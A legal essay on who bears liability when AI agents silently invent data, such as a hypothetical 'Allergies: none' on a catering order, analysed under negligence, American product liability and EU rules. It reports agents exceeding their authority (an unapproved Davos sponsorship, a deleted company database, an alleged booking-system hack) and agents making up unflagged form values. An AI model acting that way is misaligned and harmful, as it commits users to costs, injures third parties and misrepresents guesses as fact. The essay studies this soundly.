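One of Yao's examples is a real case, which the New York Times reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and overnight it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Heyneman couldn't pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao would ask whether Heyneman had a real chance to check the commitment before the agent made it.

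Yao derives a "Reasonable Agent" standard from such cases. The AI agent should describe an act and get the user's approval before doing anything that is irreversible, affects a third party, involves significant money or has legal consequences. The coding tools Claude Code and Codex already ask for approval before some operations, such as running commands or using the network, but they base those checks on technical risk, so submitting a caterer's form might look like one harmless network request.

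Approval helps only if the description includes the guess. The office manager would have quickly approved "Order lunch for 40 at $1,200?", but seeing "Allergies: none" on the same screen might have stopped her. The list of acts is also very broad, since nearly every order affects a third party. A vendor that followed it literally would interrupt people so often that many would stop reading the requests.

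### What is one question worth?

A formula from American law gives a rough way to decide which interruptions are worthwhile. Judge Learned Hand set it out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Omitting the precaution is negligent if

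B < P × L.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) presents this as a definition that some scholars use and others dispute. Juries are usually asked to consider a reasonable person rather than a formula, and English judges weigh similar factors without calculating a result. Still, using the formula forces both sides to state their assumptions.

Take some invented figures for the lunch. Asking about allergies costs $0.50 of the office manager's time. Entering "none" without asking leads to the $60,000 injury once in 2,000 orders. The expected harm per order is

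P × L = 1/2,000 × $60,000 = $30.

Asking costs $0.50 per order, far less than the $30 cost of guessing, so it is negligent not to ask. Over 2,000 orders, asking would cost $1,000 and guessing would cost $60,000.

Strictly, P should be only the part of the risk that the precaution removes, because the office manager may not know the answer or may get it wrong. If asking prevented only one injury in ten, asking would still be worth $3 an order. The conclusion also holds if the estimate of the risk is poor, because the injury would have to be as rare as one in 120,000 orders before the two sides balanced. This matters because nobody has measured how often a guess puts someone in hospital. Benchmarks measure only how often agents guess in tests.

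The same calculation doesn't justify asking about every field. Suppose the form has 30 other blank fields, for things like napkin colour, and a wrong guess in any one of them causes $5 of annoyance once in 100 orders. The expected loss is $0.05 per field, a tenth of the cost of a question. Asking about all 30 would cost $15 per order and save $1.50. It could also be dangerous, because if the longer list made the office manager skip the allergy question in one order out of ten, the expected harm would rise by $3, twice what the other questions save. A careful vendor therefore has to sort fields by what happens if the guess is wrong.

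Delay can change the result too. Suppose one allergy question in ten gets no reply before the kitchen's deadline, and a missed lunch costs $200. The burden of waiting rises to $20.50, which is still less than $30. If two in ten get no reply, the burden is $40.50, and the agent no longer has to wait under the formula. But that would not excuse writing "none" on a form that accepts free text, because writing "not known, please check with the client" takes almost no effort.

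B is the burden of the missing precaution, which is small here because an AI agent that asks about allergies is nearly as useful as one that doesn't. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* anticipates that developers might argue that the benefits of AI agents are so large that even serious risks are small beside them. That argument would be relevant only if the guest claimed that the vendor should have withdrawn the product altogether.

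### Does published evidence make a guess foreseeable?

Lior (2024) observes in *Holding AI Accountable* that AI developers often claim they cannot know how a system reached a harmful decision. In a negligence case, this becomes an argument that the harm was unforeseeable. Abungu expects claimants to describe the risk in general terms, because that makes the harm seem more foreseeable, and defendants to describe the exact chain of events. He cites Gabriel Weil and Maarten Herbosch as favouring the general description, and other scholars who think it is unclear what courts will do.

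On the wider description, the published tests are strong evidence against a vendor. Tzanis and Klontzas had already shown language models inventing values for required fields, and a business that sells AI agents should follow research on how they fail. The event company can more plausibly say that it never read the paper. Its own records would matter more than the paper. If earlier orders had gone out with invented entries and a client had complained, the company would already have known about the problem.

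A published test has limits as evidence. Negligence depends on what the defendant knew or should have known before the lunch, so later research doesn't count. A vendor could also support a claim that it took care by showing that its own product performed well on the same kind of test. Even if the defendant could foresee the guess, the guest must still identify a precaution that was worth taking to show carelessness.

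Ramakrishnan raises the more troubling concern that if test results help claimants, developers have a reason to investigate and publish less, at a time when society relies on them to find the risks. A court can reduce that incentive by asking what a reasonable developer would have discovered. Published independent tests also help, because they create a record even if the vendor does no testing of its own.

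Yao accepts that courts can treat failures like this as foreseeable but thinks that this doesn't solve the harder problem of how to divide the blame, because the vendor, the event company and perhaps the model developer could all have foreseen that an AI agent might guess.

### Can a company's own rules count against it?

Model developers publish rules on how their models should behave, and deployers add their own instructions. The AI agent at PocketOS, for example, had a written rule never to guess. American courts generally admit a company's internal rules as evidence of what reasonable care requires, but don't treat them as the legal standard. If they did, a company with ambitious rules would face more legal risk than a company with none.

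If a model developer's published rules required the model to ask before assuming anything that could affect a person's safety, the guest could use them to show that the developer recognized the danger and thought asking was practical. The rules alone would not prove negligence when a model failed to ask. Writing a rule does not ensure that a model will follow it, so the court would have to examine how well the developer trained and tested for the behaviour. The developer would look much worse if nobody had tested the rule than if it had tested the rule and the model occasionally broke it.

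Many developers have voluntarily promised governments that they would guard against models that behave in seriously harmful ways. Ramakrishnan argues that these developers should not be able to deny a duty to take such care, even though victims seldom relied on the promises. He presents this as an extension of existing law. A developer's published rule for how its model should behave is weaker support for a duty, because no government obtained it on the public's behalf.

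Common practice is relevant to negligence, so vendors may point out that their competitors' agents guess too. But the practice must also withstand "logical scrutiny", a phrase quoted in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*. An industry would have trouble justifying a guess when asking a question costs fifty cents and is worth $30.

### When somebody else fails to check

The guest must also show that the injury would not have happened but for the carelessness, which can defeat an otherwise strong claim. If the office manager would have answered "none that I know of" without checking with anyone, asking the manager would not have prevented the injury. The guest has a better argument that the agent should have told the caterer the answer was unknown, because the kitchen might then have checked or left out the nuts.

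More than one person's failure can pass this test. If either a stop built by the vendor or a review by the event company would have prevented the injury, both omissions caused it. So the guest seldom needs the English rule on "material contribution", which, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), covers cases where no single breach was necessary or sufficient for the harm.

A defendant may still argue that someone else's later conduct broke the chain of causation. The Taskforce compares an AI developer to a knife manufacturer, which generally isn't liable when a criminal decides to stab someone. Freshfields report that the Taskforce treats autonomous acts by the AI system differently. Unlike the criminal, a person who fails to check a form hasn't chosen the harm, and one reason to design a system that asks is that busy people overlook things. An ordinary missed check should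 therefore affect how the parties share the loss without breaking the chain of causation.

The argument for holding a person responsible is stronger if that person knew the information was wrong. Suppose the office manager saw "Allergies: none" on a draft order, remembered that a colleague couldn't eat nuts, and approved the order anyway. A court could well find that her decision, not the agent's guess, was the legal cause of the injury. The argument is weakest against the caterer, which read a clear answer on its own form and had no reason to doubt it.

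Professionals have to check an AI's output more carefully than other users do. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge found that they had abandoned their duty to make sure their filings were accurate. Yao would shift some of the blame to the developer if its product presented invented material as fact, because the professional would then have less reason to suspect that it needed checking.

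A deployer can also require a check that nobody could perform properly. If one employee at the event company had to approve 200 orders an hour, they would have 18 seconds for each, and the company could hardly blame them for missing a word. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law and technology publication, warns that such a person can become a "liability sponge" for defects in the system. Under English law, blaming the employee would do little to protect the company, because an employer is generally liable for an employee's carelessness at work.

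### Harm that remains after reasonable care

The lawyer Donald Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents pose to third parties. In the lunch example, suppose the vendor builds a stop that works in 99% of the orders with a blank allergy field. The injury now happens once in 200,000 orders, and the expected harm is $0.30 an order. If the only further precaution is to pay a person $2 to read each order, the formula does not require it. A guest who is still injured loses as much as before, but because nobody was negligent, negligence law leaves the guest to bear the loss. Freshfields quote the Taskforce's description of this result: "the risk of harm lies where it falls".

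Hawthorne's doubt is less convincing when an agent guesses to fill a gap that a simple rule would have caught. It applies best to gaps the agent can't detect, and to the few guesses that get past good safeguards.

One response is strict liability, under which the defendant pays however careful it was. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite, which can injure people even when everyone takes care. That comparison seems strained for an agent doing a low-risk task such as ordering sandwiches. Calo thinks courts that regard AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, wants changes that would make AI companies liable for what their systems do. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the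 Future*, defends the existing general rules and warns that laws written for a particular technology tend to become outdated and favour established companies.

Ramakrishnan proposes an intermediate rule that would let an injured person take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness when a model clearly fails to perform as safely as people are entitled to expect. The guest would have a good argument that a false allergy declaration is such a failure. The rule would spare claimants some of the difficulty of investigating a vendor's engineering, but they could still lose if the developer persuaded the jury that it had been careful.

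### Losses that are only financial

The guest's lost earnings are recoverable because they follow from a physical injury. A claim for pure economic loss usually fails at the first step, because there is ordinarily no duty to protect strangers from such loss. Ramakrishnan illustrates the American rule with two cases. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender that relied on a careless audit could not recover its money from the accountants in negligence. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a business that had hired a ship could not recover for losing the use of it after a dry dock carelessly damaged the propeller.

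The car-rental businesses that depended on PocketOS resemble the business that hired the ship. They lost the use of software that another company owned and let them use under a contract. On this reasoning, if they sued the vendor or the model developer in negligence, they would have little chance of recovering lost trade. Their realistic claim is against PocketOS, under whatever contract they signed.

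Judges have feared that without this rule, one careless act could create claims with no clear limit. An AI agent that deletes one database can interrupt hundreds of businesses, each with its own customers. But the rule also excludes people with obvious grievances. Axios describes an Australian case in which a user asked an AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. That person lost a place in the class but suffered no injury or property damage.

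According to Bristows' *Can AI be sued?*, the Taskforce's draft statement on English law treats the negligence analysis as essentially the same for physical and economic loss. Courts do ask the same questions about both, but English judges find a duty to prevent purely financial loss much less readily, usually only where the defendant took on some responsibility toward the claimant. In Canada, direct dealing of the sort Air Canada had with Jake Moffatt can create such a duty, but a vendor that has never heard of the caterer has no comparable relationship with it.

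Suppose the AI agent invents a headcount of 400, and the caterer buys $12,000 worth of food for an event company that turns out to be insolvent. The caterer has a good contract claim against the event company, but the company can't pay. Under the ordinary rule, the caterer has no negligence claim against the vendor, even though the vendor could pay.

Ramakrishnan proposes changing this for the worst cases by giving developers a duty to take care not to release agents whose behaviour would be fraud, or another intentional wrong, if a human did it. An unflagged guess might qualify. A person who states something as fact without caring whether it is true can be liable for deceit, and a clerk who wrote "400" with no idea of the number would come close to that. A clerk who sincerely but foolishly believed the number was 400 would only be careless, and the caterer would still go unpaid. A court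 applying the proposed duty to a guess would have to decide which clerk the AI agent resembles.

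## Is an AI agent that guesses silently a defective product?

A product liability claim is about the AI agent itself, not what people at the vendor or the event company did, which is the subject of a negligence claim. The lunch guest would have to show that the agent was a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused the $60,000 injury. The vendor is the natural defendant, because American product liability falls on businesses that sell or distribute a product, and the event company only used the agent.

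### Does American law treat software as a product?

American courts have long refused to treat ideas and information as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the book's contents were not a product, so the publisher was not strictly liable. Other courts reached the same result for role-playing games, films and video games that parents blamed for their children's deaths.

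The judges in *Winter* distinguished the encyclopedia from aeronautical charts, which earlier courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. They added, without having to decide the point, that software that fails to yield the result it was designed for might also be a product. Even so, Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023* (2023) reported that most decisions pointed against treating computerized information as a product. Under the third Restatement of Torts, a product is tangible personal property, but other things can count if they are distributed and used in a sufficiently similar way.

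Judges have since begun to separate an app's design from the content it carries. In 2022, a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed in a Florida trial court that the ride-hailing app had distracted the driver. The court held that the app was a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app, not an idea it expressed. In 2023, a California state judge found Facebook as a whole more like a service than a product, while a federal judge in the state, the National Law Review notes, examined social media platforms feature by feature.

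In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida took the same approach to an app built on a language model. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, took his own life following months of conversations with the app's chatbots. She complained about both what the chatbots had written and design choices, such as not confirming users' ages and having characters imitate human mannerisms. Judge Anne Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in it rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app".

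Conway had to assume at that stage that Garcia's allegations were true, and the parties settled before any court decided whether the app was defective. Lawyers disagree about how much the order decided. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) treat it as part of a shift towards seeing software as a product rather than a service, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as still open. The order's wording favours McWaters and Stubblefield's view, but a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thinks early wins like this one may prove to be false hope for claimants.

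The closest rulings of 2026 have not settled the question. In March a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent over addictive design features, but SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* notes that the court would not extend product liability to social media. In April, as Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports, a federal judge let a suit against OpenAI over a murder-suicide continue, but the ruling concerned only the suit's overlap with a state court case.

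The most important pending cases are in San Francisco, where a judge coordinated several suits against OpenAI in February as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026). That title does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product, and OpenAI's filings there describe it as a service. By July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the suits as still under way on 1 December.

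In suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI also denies that ChatGPT is a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google argues a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable targets for this kind of claim.

The lunch vendor could argue, as Google did, that the entry "none" is information, and that it did harm only because the kitchen believed it, much as readers had believed the mushroom book. The guest would do better to challenge the feature that let the AI agent submit a value nobody had supplied, which would be just as dangerous if the form had a tick box instead of a text field. Under Conway's approach, the claim would then concern a defect in the software. An AI agent is also easier to describe as a tool than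 a chatbot is, because it places orders as well as producing text. This is an argument by analogy, since none of these rulings concerns an AI agent's action.

It should not matter that the guest neither bought nor used the AI agent. Conway cited a 1976 decision in which Florida's Supreme Court extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders. Every other state that had considered the question had already done the same.

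The model developer is harder to hold liable. Conway let Garcia proceed against Google as an alleged component maker. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the maker substantially took part in integrating it and the integration caused the defect. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology and specialized computing services. A developer that only sells access to a general-purpose model would deny that either rule applies, but that would be harder if its engineers had helped the vendor build the ordering agent.

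### The test for a defective design

Section 2 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) divides defects into three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, and the seller is liable for it even if it took all possible care. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative could have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The same test applies to missing or inadequate warnings, with a reasonable warning in place of the alternative design.

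A design claim under section 2 is therefore close to negligence, because both depend on whether a precaution was worth taking. A court would more likely treat the guess as a design problem than as a manufacturing defect, because every customer gets the same software and occasional wrong output is a known property of language models, not a fault in one copy. The guest might prefer to claim a manufacturing defect, since the vendor's care would then be no defence. If the vendor had designed the AI agent to ask about blank medical fields, the guest could argue that the agent departed from that design when it guessed.

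Not every state follows section 2. Some courts ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. California lets a claimant use either approach in suitable cases, and once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Putting that burden on the manufacturer would help the guest, because the vendor has the engineering records.

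McGuireWoods' *Decisions in Pelvic Mesh Suit Clarify West Virginia Products Liability Law* explains that a claimant in West Virginia must prove that a feasible alternative design would have substantially reduced the risk of the injury, but need not prove that it would have eliminated the risk. The lunch guest would need this lower standard, since a colleague might forget to mention an allergy even when asked.

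### Four alternative designs

| Alternative design | Main cost | Vendor's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| The AI agent must ask the user about a blank allergy field | An interruption, and delay if nobody answers | The user might have replied "none" without checking |
| Code refuses to submit any value without a recorded source | Harmless defaults also stop orders | Software can't always tell an invention from a sensible inference |
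| The user must confirm before any irreversible act | Reading time on every order, and careless approvals | The user would have approved this order anyway |
| A lookup shows every record that matches | Changes to the tool, and exposure of other people's data | There were no allergy records, and another company may control the tool |

The required question suits the guest's case best because it interrupts the user only over a field where a wrong entry can injure somebody. This caterer's form had a required field labelled "allergies", so the vendor would have a poor excuse for an agent that failed to recognise it. The vendor would have a fairer objection if the form were unusual, because caterers also use labels such as "dietary needs" or "special requirements", and no fixed list would catch them all.

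A design that refuses to submit invented values would cover more cases. The vendor's software would label each value with its source, such as the user's message or a stored record, and ordinary code would block the order if a required value had no label. A label can still be wrong. The related design that Tzanis and Klontzas tested sometimes filled a gap with another value from the request. Similarly, the lunch agent might enter "none" and give "order lunch for 40" as its source. The vendor could reasonably limit the block to entries that affect health or large sums of money.

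A confirmation screen may add little once another safeguard is in place, even if it displays the allergy entry. In the earlier invented figures, guessing caused $30 of expected harm per order. A required question that prevented nine in ten injuries would reduce that to $3. A confirmation screen that prevented one in twenty of the remaining injuries would save $0.15 per order, less than the $0.25 it might cost someone to read it. A vendor that had already built the question could defend leaving out the screen.

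The fourth design matters in cases like Sophia Silva's reservation, though it would not have helped at lunch. Zhao and colleagues' street-address check shows that a tool can prevent such mix-ups without measurably reducing the number of completed tasks. If a separate company built the lookup tool, that company is the better defendant. A vendor that supplies both the tool and the AI agent can't shift the blame this way.

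If the vendor adds a required question after the guest's injury, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally stops the guest from using that change in a US federal court to prove that the original design was defective. The guest could still use it to show that the question was feasible, if the vendor disputed that.

### Would a warning have been enough?

The vendor might argue that it needed only to warn the event company. Under the second Restatement of Torts, a seller that gave a warning could assume that people would read and follow it, and the product was not defective if following the warning made it safe. The American Law Institute abandoned that approach in comment l to section 2 of the newer Restatement. If the seller can reasonably design a risk out of the product, it generally has to do so, and a warning that leaves a significant part of the risk in place is no substitute.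 The Institute reasoned that a warning may not reach users, and that those it does reach may be inattentive or have little motive to follow it.

That comment applies well to the allergy field. The guest could never have seen a warning given to the event company, and the office manager who used the AI agent might not have seen it either. Having the agent ask one question would remove most of the risk without relying on anyone to remember a warning.

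Failure to warn is also a separate claim, and it matters most if the guest can't prove a reasonable alternative design. A useful warning would tell the deployer that the AI agent may fill required fields with unsupported values without marking them. The event company could then have reviewed allergy entries or kept the agent away from forms that contained them. There is usually no duty to warn of an obvious danger, and the vendor might argue that everybody knows AI makes mistakes. But someone who knows that may still not know that the agent turns a blank into a definite statement about 40 people's health.

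The guest would still have to prove that a warning would have changed the outcome. Conway noted in *Garcia* that a failure-to-warn claim fails if the claimant did not read the product's warnings or already knew the risk. By analogy, the vendor would look for evidence that the event company never opened its manuals or had already caught the agent inventing entries. Neither fact would rebut the design claim, because a required question would still reach users who don't read manuals.

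### A start time that the surgeon never chose

The closest precedent involves hospital software that supplied a value without its user's knowledge. On 5 April 2016 Alexandria Booth, a surgeon in Virginia, removed the gall bladder of Michael Taylor, a 25-year-old with sleep apnoea. She wanted a monitor to measure his blood oxygen continuously as he recovered and sound an alarm if it fell too low. At 4:34 p.m. she entered the order in software that Cerner had sold to the hospital, choosing "daily" and "once" from the menus. She didn't know that "once" set the start time to 10 the next morning, a default that the hospital had adopted to suit its pharmacy. The order screen still showed 4:34 p.m. Cerner had built that display into the software, and the hospital couldn't change it.

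The 10 a.m. start did appear on a second screen, where Booth had to approve 30 orders. The oxygen order was last, and she would have had to scroll across several screens to read all the orders in detail. The software let her sign the whole list at once, and she did. Nobody monitored Taylor's oxygen continuously that night. At about 10:30 a.m. Booth found him unresponsive, and he suffered brain damage.

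Taylor's grandmother, Ruby Lowe, settled a separate suit against the hospital and Booth's employer, and sued Cerner for $50 million. The trial judge ruled for Cerner without a trial. In the Fourth Circuit's *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022), two of the three judges set that ruling aside and sent both of her claims, for negligent design and failure to warn, back for trial, without finding Cerner liable. Their opinion isn't binding precedent. Because it applied Virginia's negligence rules for products, they did not have to decide whether software is a product under strict liability.

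Lowe's experts relied on published standards for the usability of medical software. One, from a US government standards agency, lists "Inadequate Feedback About Automation" among the causes of user error, which describes an unflagged guess well. Another expert applied an industry standard that says software should help people avoid mistakes or recover from them easily. The majority held that a jury could find two defects, the misleading start time and the ability to approve orders unseen. The lunch guest would have more trouble finding a recognized standard to cite, because Zhao and colleagues' look-or-ask standard is only a research proposal. But Virginia also lets a claimant rely on what reasonable users expect, and few people would expect an ordering agent to make up medical information.

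A doctor at another hospital had complained to Cerner in 2009 that the software had overridden an intended start time, leaving a patient without medication until the next day. Cerner responded by displaying the time in a brighter colour at that hospital. The complaint did not mention any injury, but the majority thought it was enough to show that Cerner knew of the danger. An AI agent's vendor should therefore take a complaint about an invented dietary entry seriously even if nobody fell ill.

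Cerner also blamed the hospital's settings, Booth's failure to notice the time, and the nurses, who had missed a check of Taylor's vital signs. The majority replied that an injury can have several legal causes and that Lowe did not have to rule out the others. To avoid liability this way, Cerner would have to prove that somebody else's negligence had caused the injury and that its own negligence had not contributed "in the slightest degree". On that reasoning, the lunch vendor could not defeat the guest's claim just by showing that the event company should have reviewed the order.

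J. Harvie Wilkinson, the dissenting judge, thought the evidence against Cerner was too weak. Hospital staff had used the software for six years without a mishap, the second screen had displayed the correct time, and the staff had failed to act on a separate handwritten order for the same monitoring. He feared that lawsuits like this one would discourage technology that makes patients safer. A vendor whose AI agent had placed thousands of lunch orders without an injury would also cite its safety record.

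The guest's case is stronger than Lowe's in that the office manager never saw the word "none", whereas Booth had a chance to see the real start time. But it is weaker in that an expert may not be able to reproduce an AI agent's guess. The 10 a.m. start was a fixed rule, so an expert could reproduce the problem by selecting "once". Lowe's case is also a useful guide to shared control. If the event company had set the AI agent never to delay an order with questions, and the vendor had designed it to report only that lunch was booked, their roles would resemble the hospital's and Cerner's.

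### The new European rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, expressly treats software as a product, which avoids most of the doubt found in American law. This includes AI systems and programs that customers use online by subscription. The directive replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that a business places on the market or puts into service from 9 December 2026. It excludes free and open-source software unless someone develops or supplies it as part of a commercial activity.

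Information alone is still not a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The lunch vendor would have a weak argument if it compared "none" with that column, because the AI agent is software and the guest's complaint would be about how it behaved.

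A product is defective under the Directive if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or less safe than EU or national law requires. Courts must consider what the public at large may expect, given factors such as the product's foreseeable uses and any ability to keep learning after sale. The guest would not have to propose an alternative design, though a cheap one would be good evidence of what people may expect. According to the Directive's preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

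Under another passage in the preamble, manufacturers that design products able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. The passage is about products that learn after sale, so a claimant could apply it to an AI agent with a fixed model only by extension. The vendor has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but published tests for invented values make that defence hard to argue.

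The vendor would be liable as the manufacturer. The model developer could be liable too, as the maker of a defective component, and the guest could claim the full amount from either. If the vendor is outside the EU, the guest may also be able to sue its importer or authorized representative. The event company is probably not liable under these rules unless it substantially modified the AI agent and then put the new version into service. Setting permissions would hardly count as a substantial modification. The event company's failure to review the order would not reduce what the vendor owes the guest, although the guest's own fault could.

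### Which losses count in Europe?

Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for death or injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, or loss or corruption of data. The Directive does not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes, data used even partly for professional purposes, or pure economic loss.

The guest's injury qualifies. The guest can recover treatment costs and lost earnings, while compensation for pain depends on national law. The caterer's $1,200 bill does not qualify, because it is a business's unpaid debt. PocketOS's claim would fail because it is a company, its database served a business, and most of its loss was interrupted trade and emergency work. An individual whose AI agent wrongly deleted family photographs could claim, though there may be no loss to compensate if they could restore the photographs at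 no cost.

Many existing AI agents will fall outside the new rules, because an agent already on the market before 9 December stays under the old ones, where the position of software is less certain. If an agent is substantially modified after that date, including through an update, the modified version comes under the new rules. Replacing the model inside an ordering agent might count as a substantial modification if it created a new risk or increased an old one, but a routine repair would not.

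Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass national laws that put the Directive into effect. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. These laws should be similar, because states may make their rules stricter or more lenient only where the Directive allows it. If a state misses the deadline, a guest there can't enforce the Directive directly against a private vendor. Judges would have to interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as possible, and the guest might have a claim against the state for any loss the delay caused. The Directive doesn't apply in England, which keeps its Consumer Protection Act 1987, so the Taskforce's doubts about software remain relevant there.

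### Two other proposals

In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim against developers for defective design and failure to warn, among other wrongs. Deployers would be liable mainly if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. The bill has not become law. If it did, the lunch guest would not have to argue that the AI agent is a product, but would still have to prove a defect.

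Senators from both parties have separately called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Their main concern is misuse and cyberattacks by rogue AI agents, not mistakes such as a badly completed order form.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to accompany the new product rules. It would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including those against deployers, by giving claimants access to evidence and letting courts presume causation in some cases. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement and withdrew the proposal later that year. A guest in the EU who wants to sue the event company must therefore rely on national fault rules, which differ by country.

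## Can a general warning or a contract term shift the risk?

A vendor can't predict which form its AI agent will fill in wrongly, but it can warn every customer that the agent may make mistakes and limit by contract what it will pay for them. General warnings helped OpenAI in an American court. German judges, however, have given little weight to the argument that everybody knows AI makes mistakes. These rulings concern false statements that people read, so they apply to an AI agent's actions only by analogy.

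### ChatGPT's warnings in Georgia

In May 2023 a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group whose board he sat on. The summary falsely described Mark Walters, a radio host, as being sued for embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl was suspicious and within 90 minutes knew it was false. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia state judge, Tracie Cason, ended the case without a trial, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) reports.

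According to a defence filing that Law360 published, a line directly below the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", and users saw another warning when they logged in. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the judge's conclusion that a reasonable user who had seen those warnings, and who knew from experience that ChatGPT produced "flat-out fictional responses", would not have taken the output as fact without trying to verify it. The output was therefore not defamatory.

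The general notices were only part of the reason for the ruling. The American think tank AEI quotes a passage in which Cason also relied on ChatGPT's replies to Riehl. These included warnings that it could not open the link to the complaint and had no information about the period when the complaint was filed, so they applied directly to the answer he was reading. Tedone (2026), in *AI one year on*, adds that the court gave significant weight to Riehl's familiarity with ChatGPT and did not create a general "reasonable AI user" test. A new user who saw only the general notice under the text box might have had better reason to believe the accusation.

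Cason also rejected the negligence argument. Walters' lawyer had argued that "a prudent man would take care not to unleash a system" that invents statements about people, according to the ABA Journal. She replied that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake, since that would amount to strict liability. AI vendors will quote this reasoning, but the lunch guest's claim is less vulnerable to it than Walters' was. Walters objected to the release of ChatGPT itself and offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently. The guest can point to a required question about allergies as a precaution and show what it would cost.

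Walters also conceded that he had suffered no actual damages. According to Eric Goldman's blog, the ruling therefore offers only limited lessons, but lawsuits of this kind will fail if disclaimers like OpenAI's are enough to defeat a defamation claim.

### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

The Regional Court of Munich I (LG München I, 2026) took a very different view in a judgment of 28 May 2026. When people typed the name of a Munich publishing business into Google, the search box suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", the German for "scam". If they accepted, Google's AI Overview, the AI-written text above the search results, began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dishonest practices. It also linked the business to unrelated companies, and the first source it cited was a law firm's warning about someone else.

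Google argued that users could follow the links and knew they should not trust AI blindly. The judges answered that people who make a statement normally can't escape liability just because others could disprove it by further research. They compared the Overview to the front page of a newspaper. Many readers never turn to the article inside, and the publisher can be liable for a self-contained claim on the front page. The judges also said the Overview would lose much of its claimed usefulness if users had to check every link. A vendor that sells an AI agent as a way to save people work would face the same difficulty.

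The two rulings reached opposite results under different legal tests. Walters sought damages and had to prove fault. The publishers sought an order forbidding the statements, which German law allowed without proof that Google had been careless. The German court did not award damages, and its reasoning would not entitle the lunch guest to any, because a German tort claim for physical injury normally requires fault.

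The readers and the presentation also differed. Cason considered one experienced journalist who had doubted the answer from the start, whereas the Munich court considered ordinary users, including those who read in a hurry. Riehl received his answer in a conversation full of caveats, while the Overview was a finished text with headings and advice. The court noted that it contained no hint of unreliability. The label above it, "Overview with AI", identified the technology but did not warn about errors.

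The court therefore did not have to decide whether a prominent warning inside the Overview would have helped Google. Its remark about further research suggests that a warning would not have helped much, although its remark about the missing hint suggests that one might have. The order is also only interim, and *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported on 15 June that Google was set to appeal.

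Four days after the Munich judgment, the Regional Court of Berlin II rejected a perfume maker's trademark claim over AI answers that listed cheaper imitations. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) explains that these answers largely kept to what the search results contained, and that the court thought users would see them as a search format, not as Google's own advertising. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) prefers the Berlin approach because treating every generated answer as the provider's own could greatly expand liability. But an unflagged guess is closer to the Munich facts, because by definition no source supports it.

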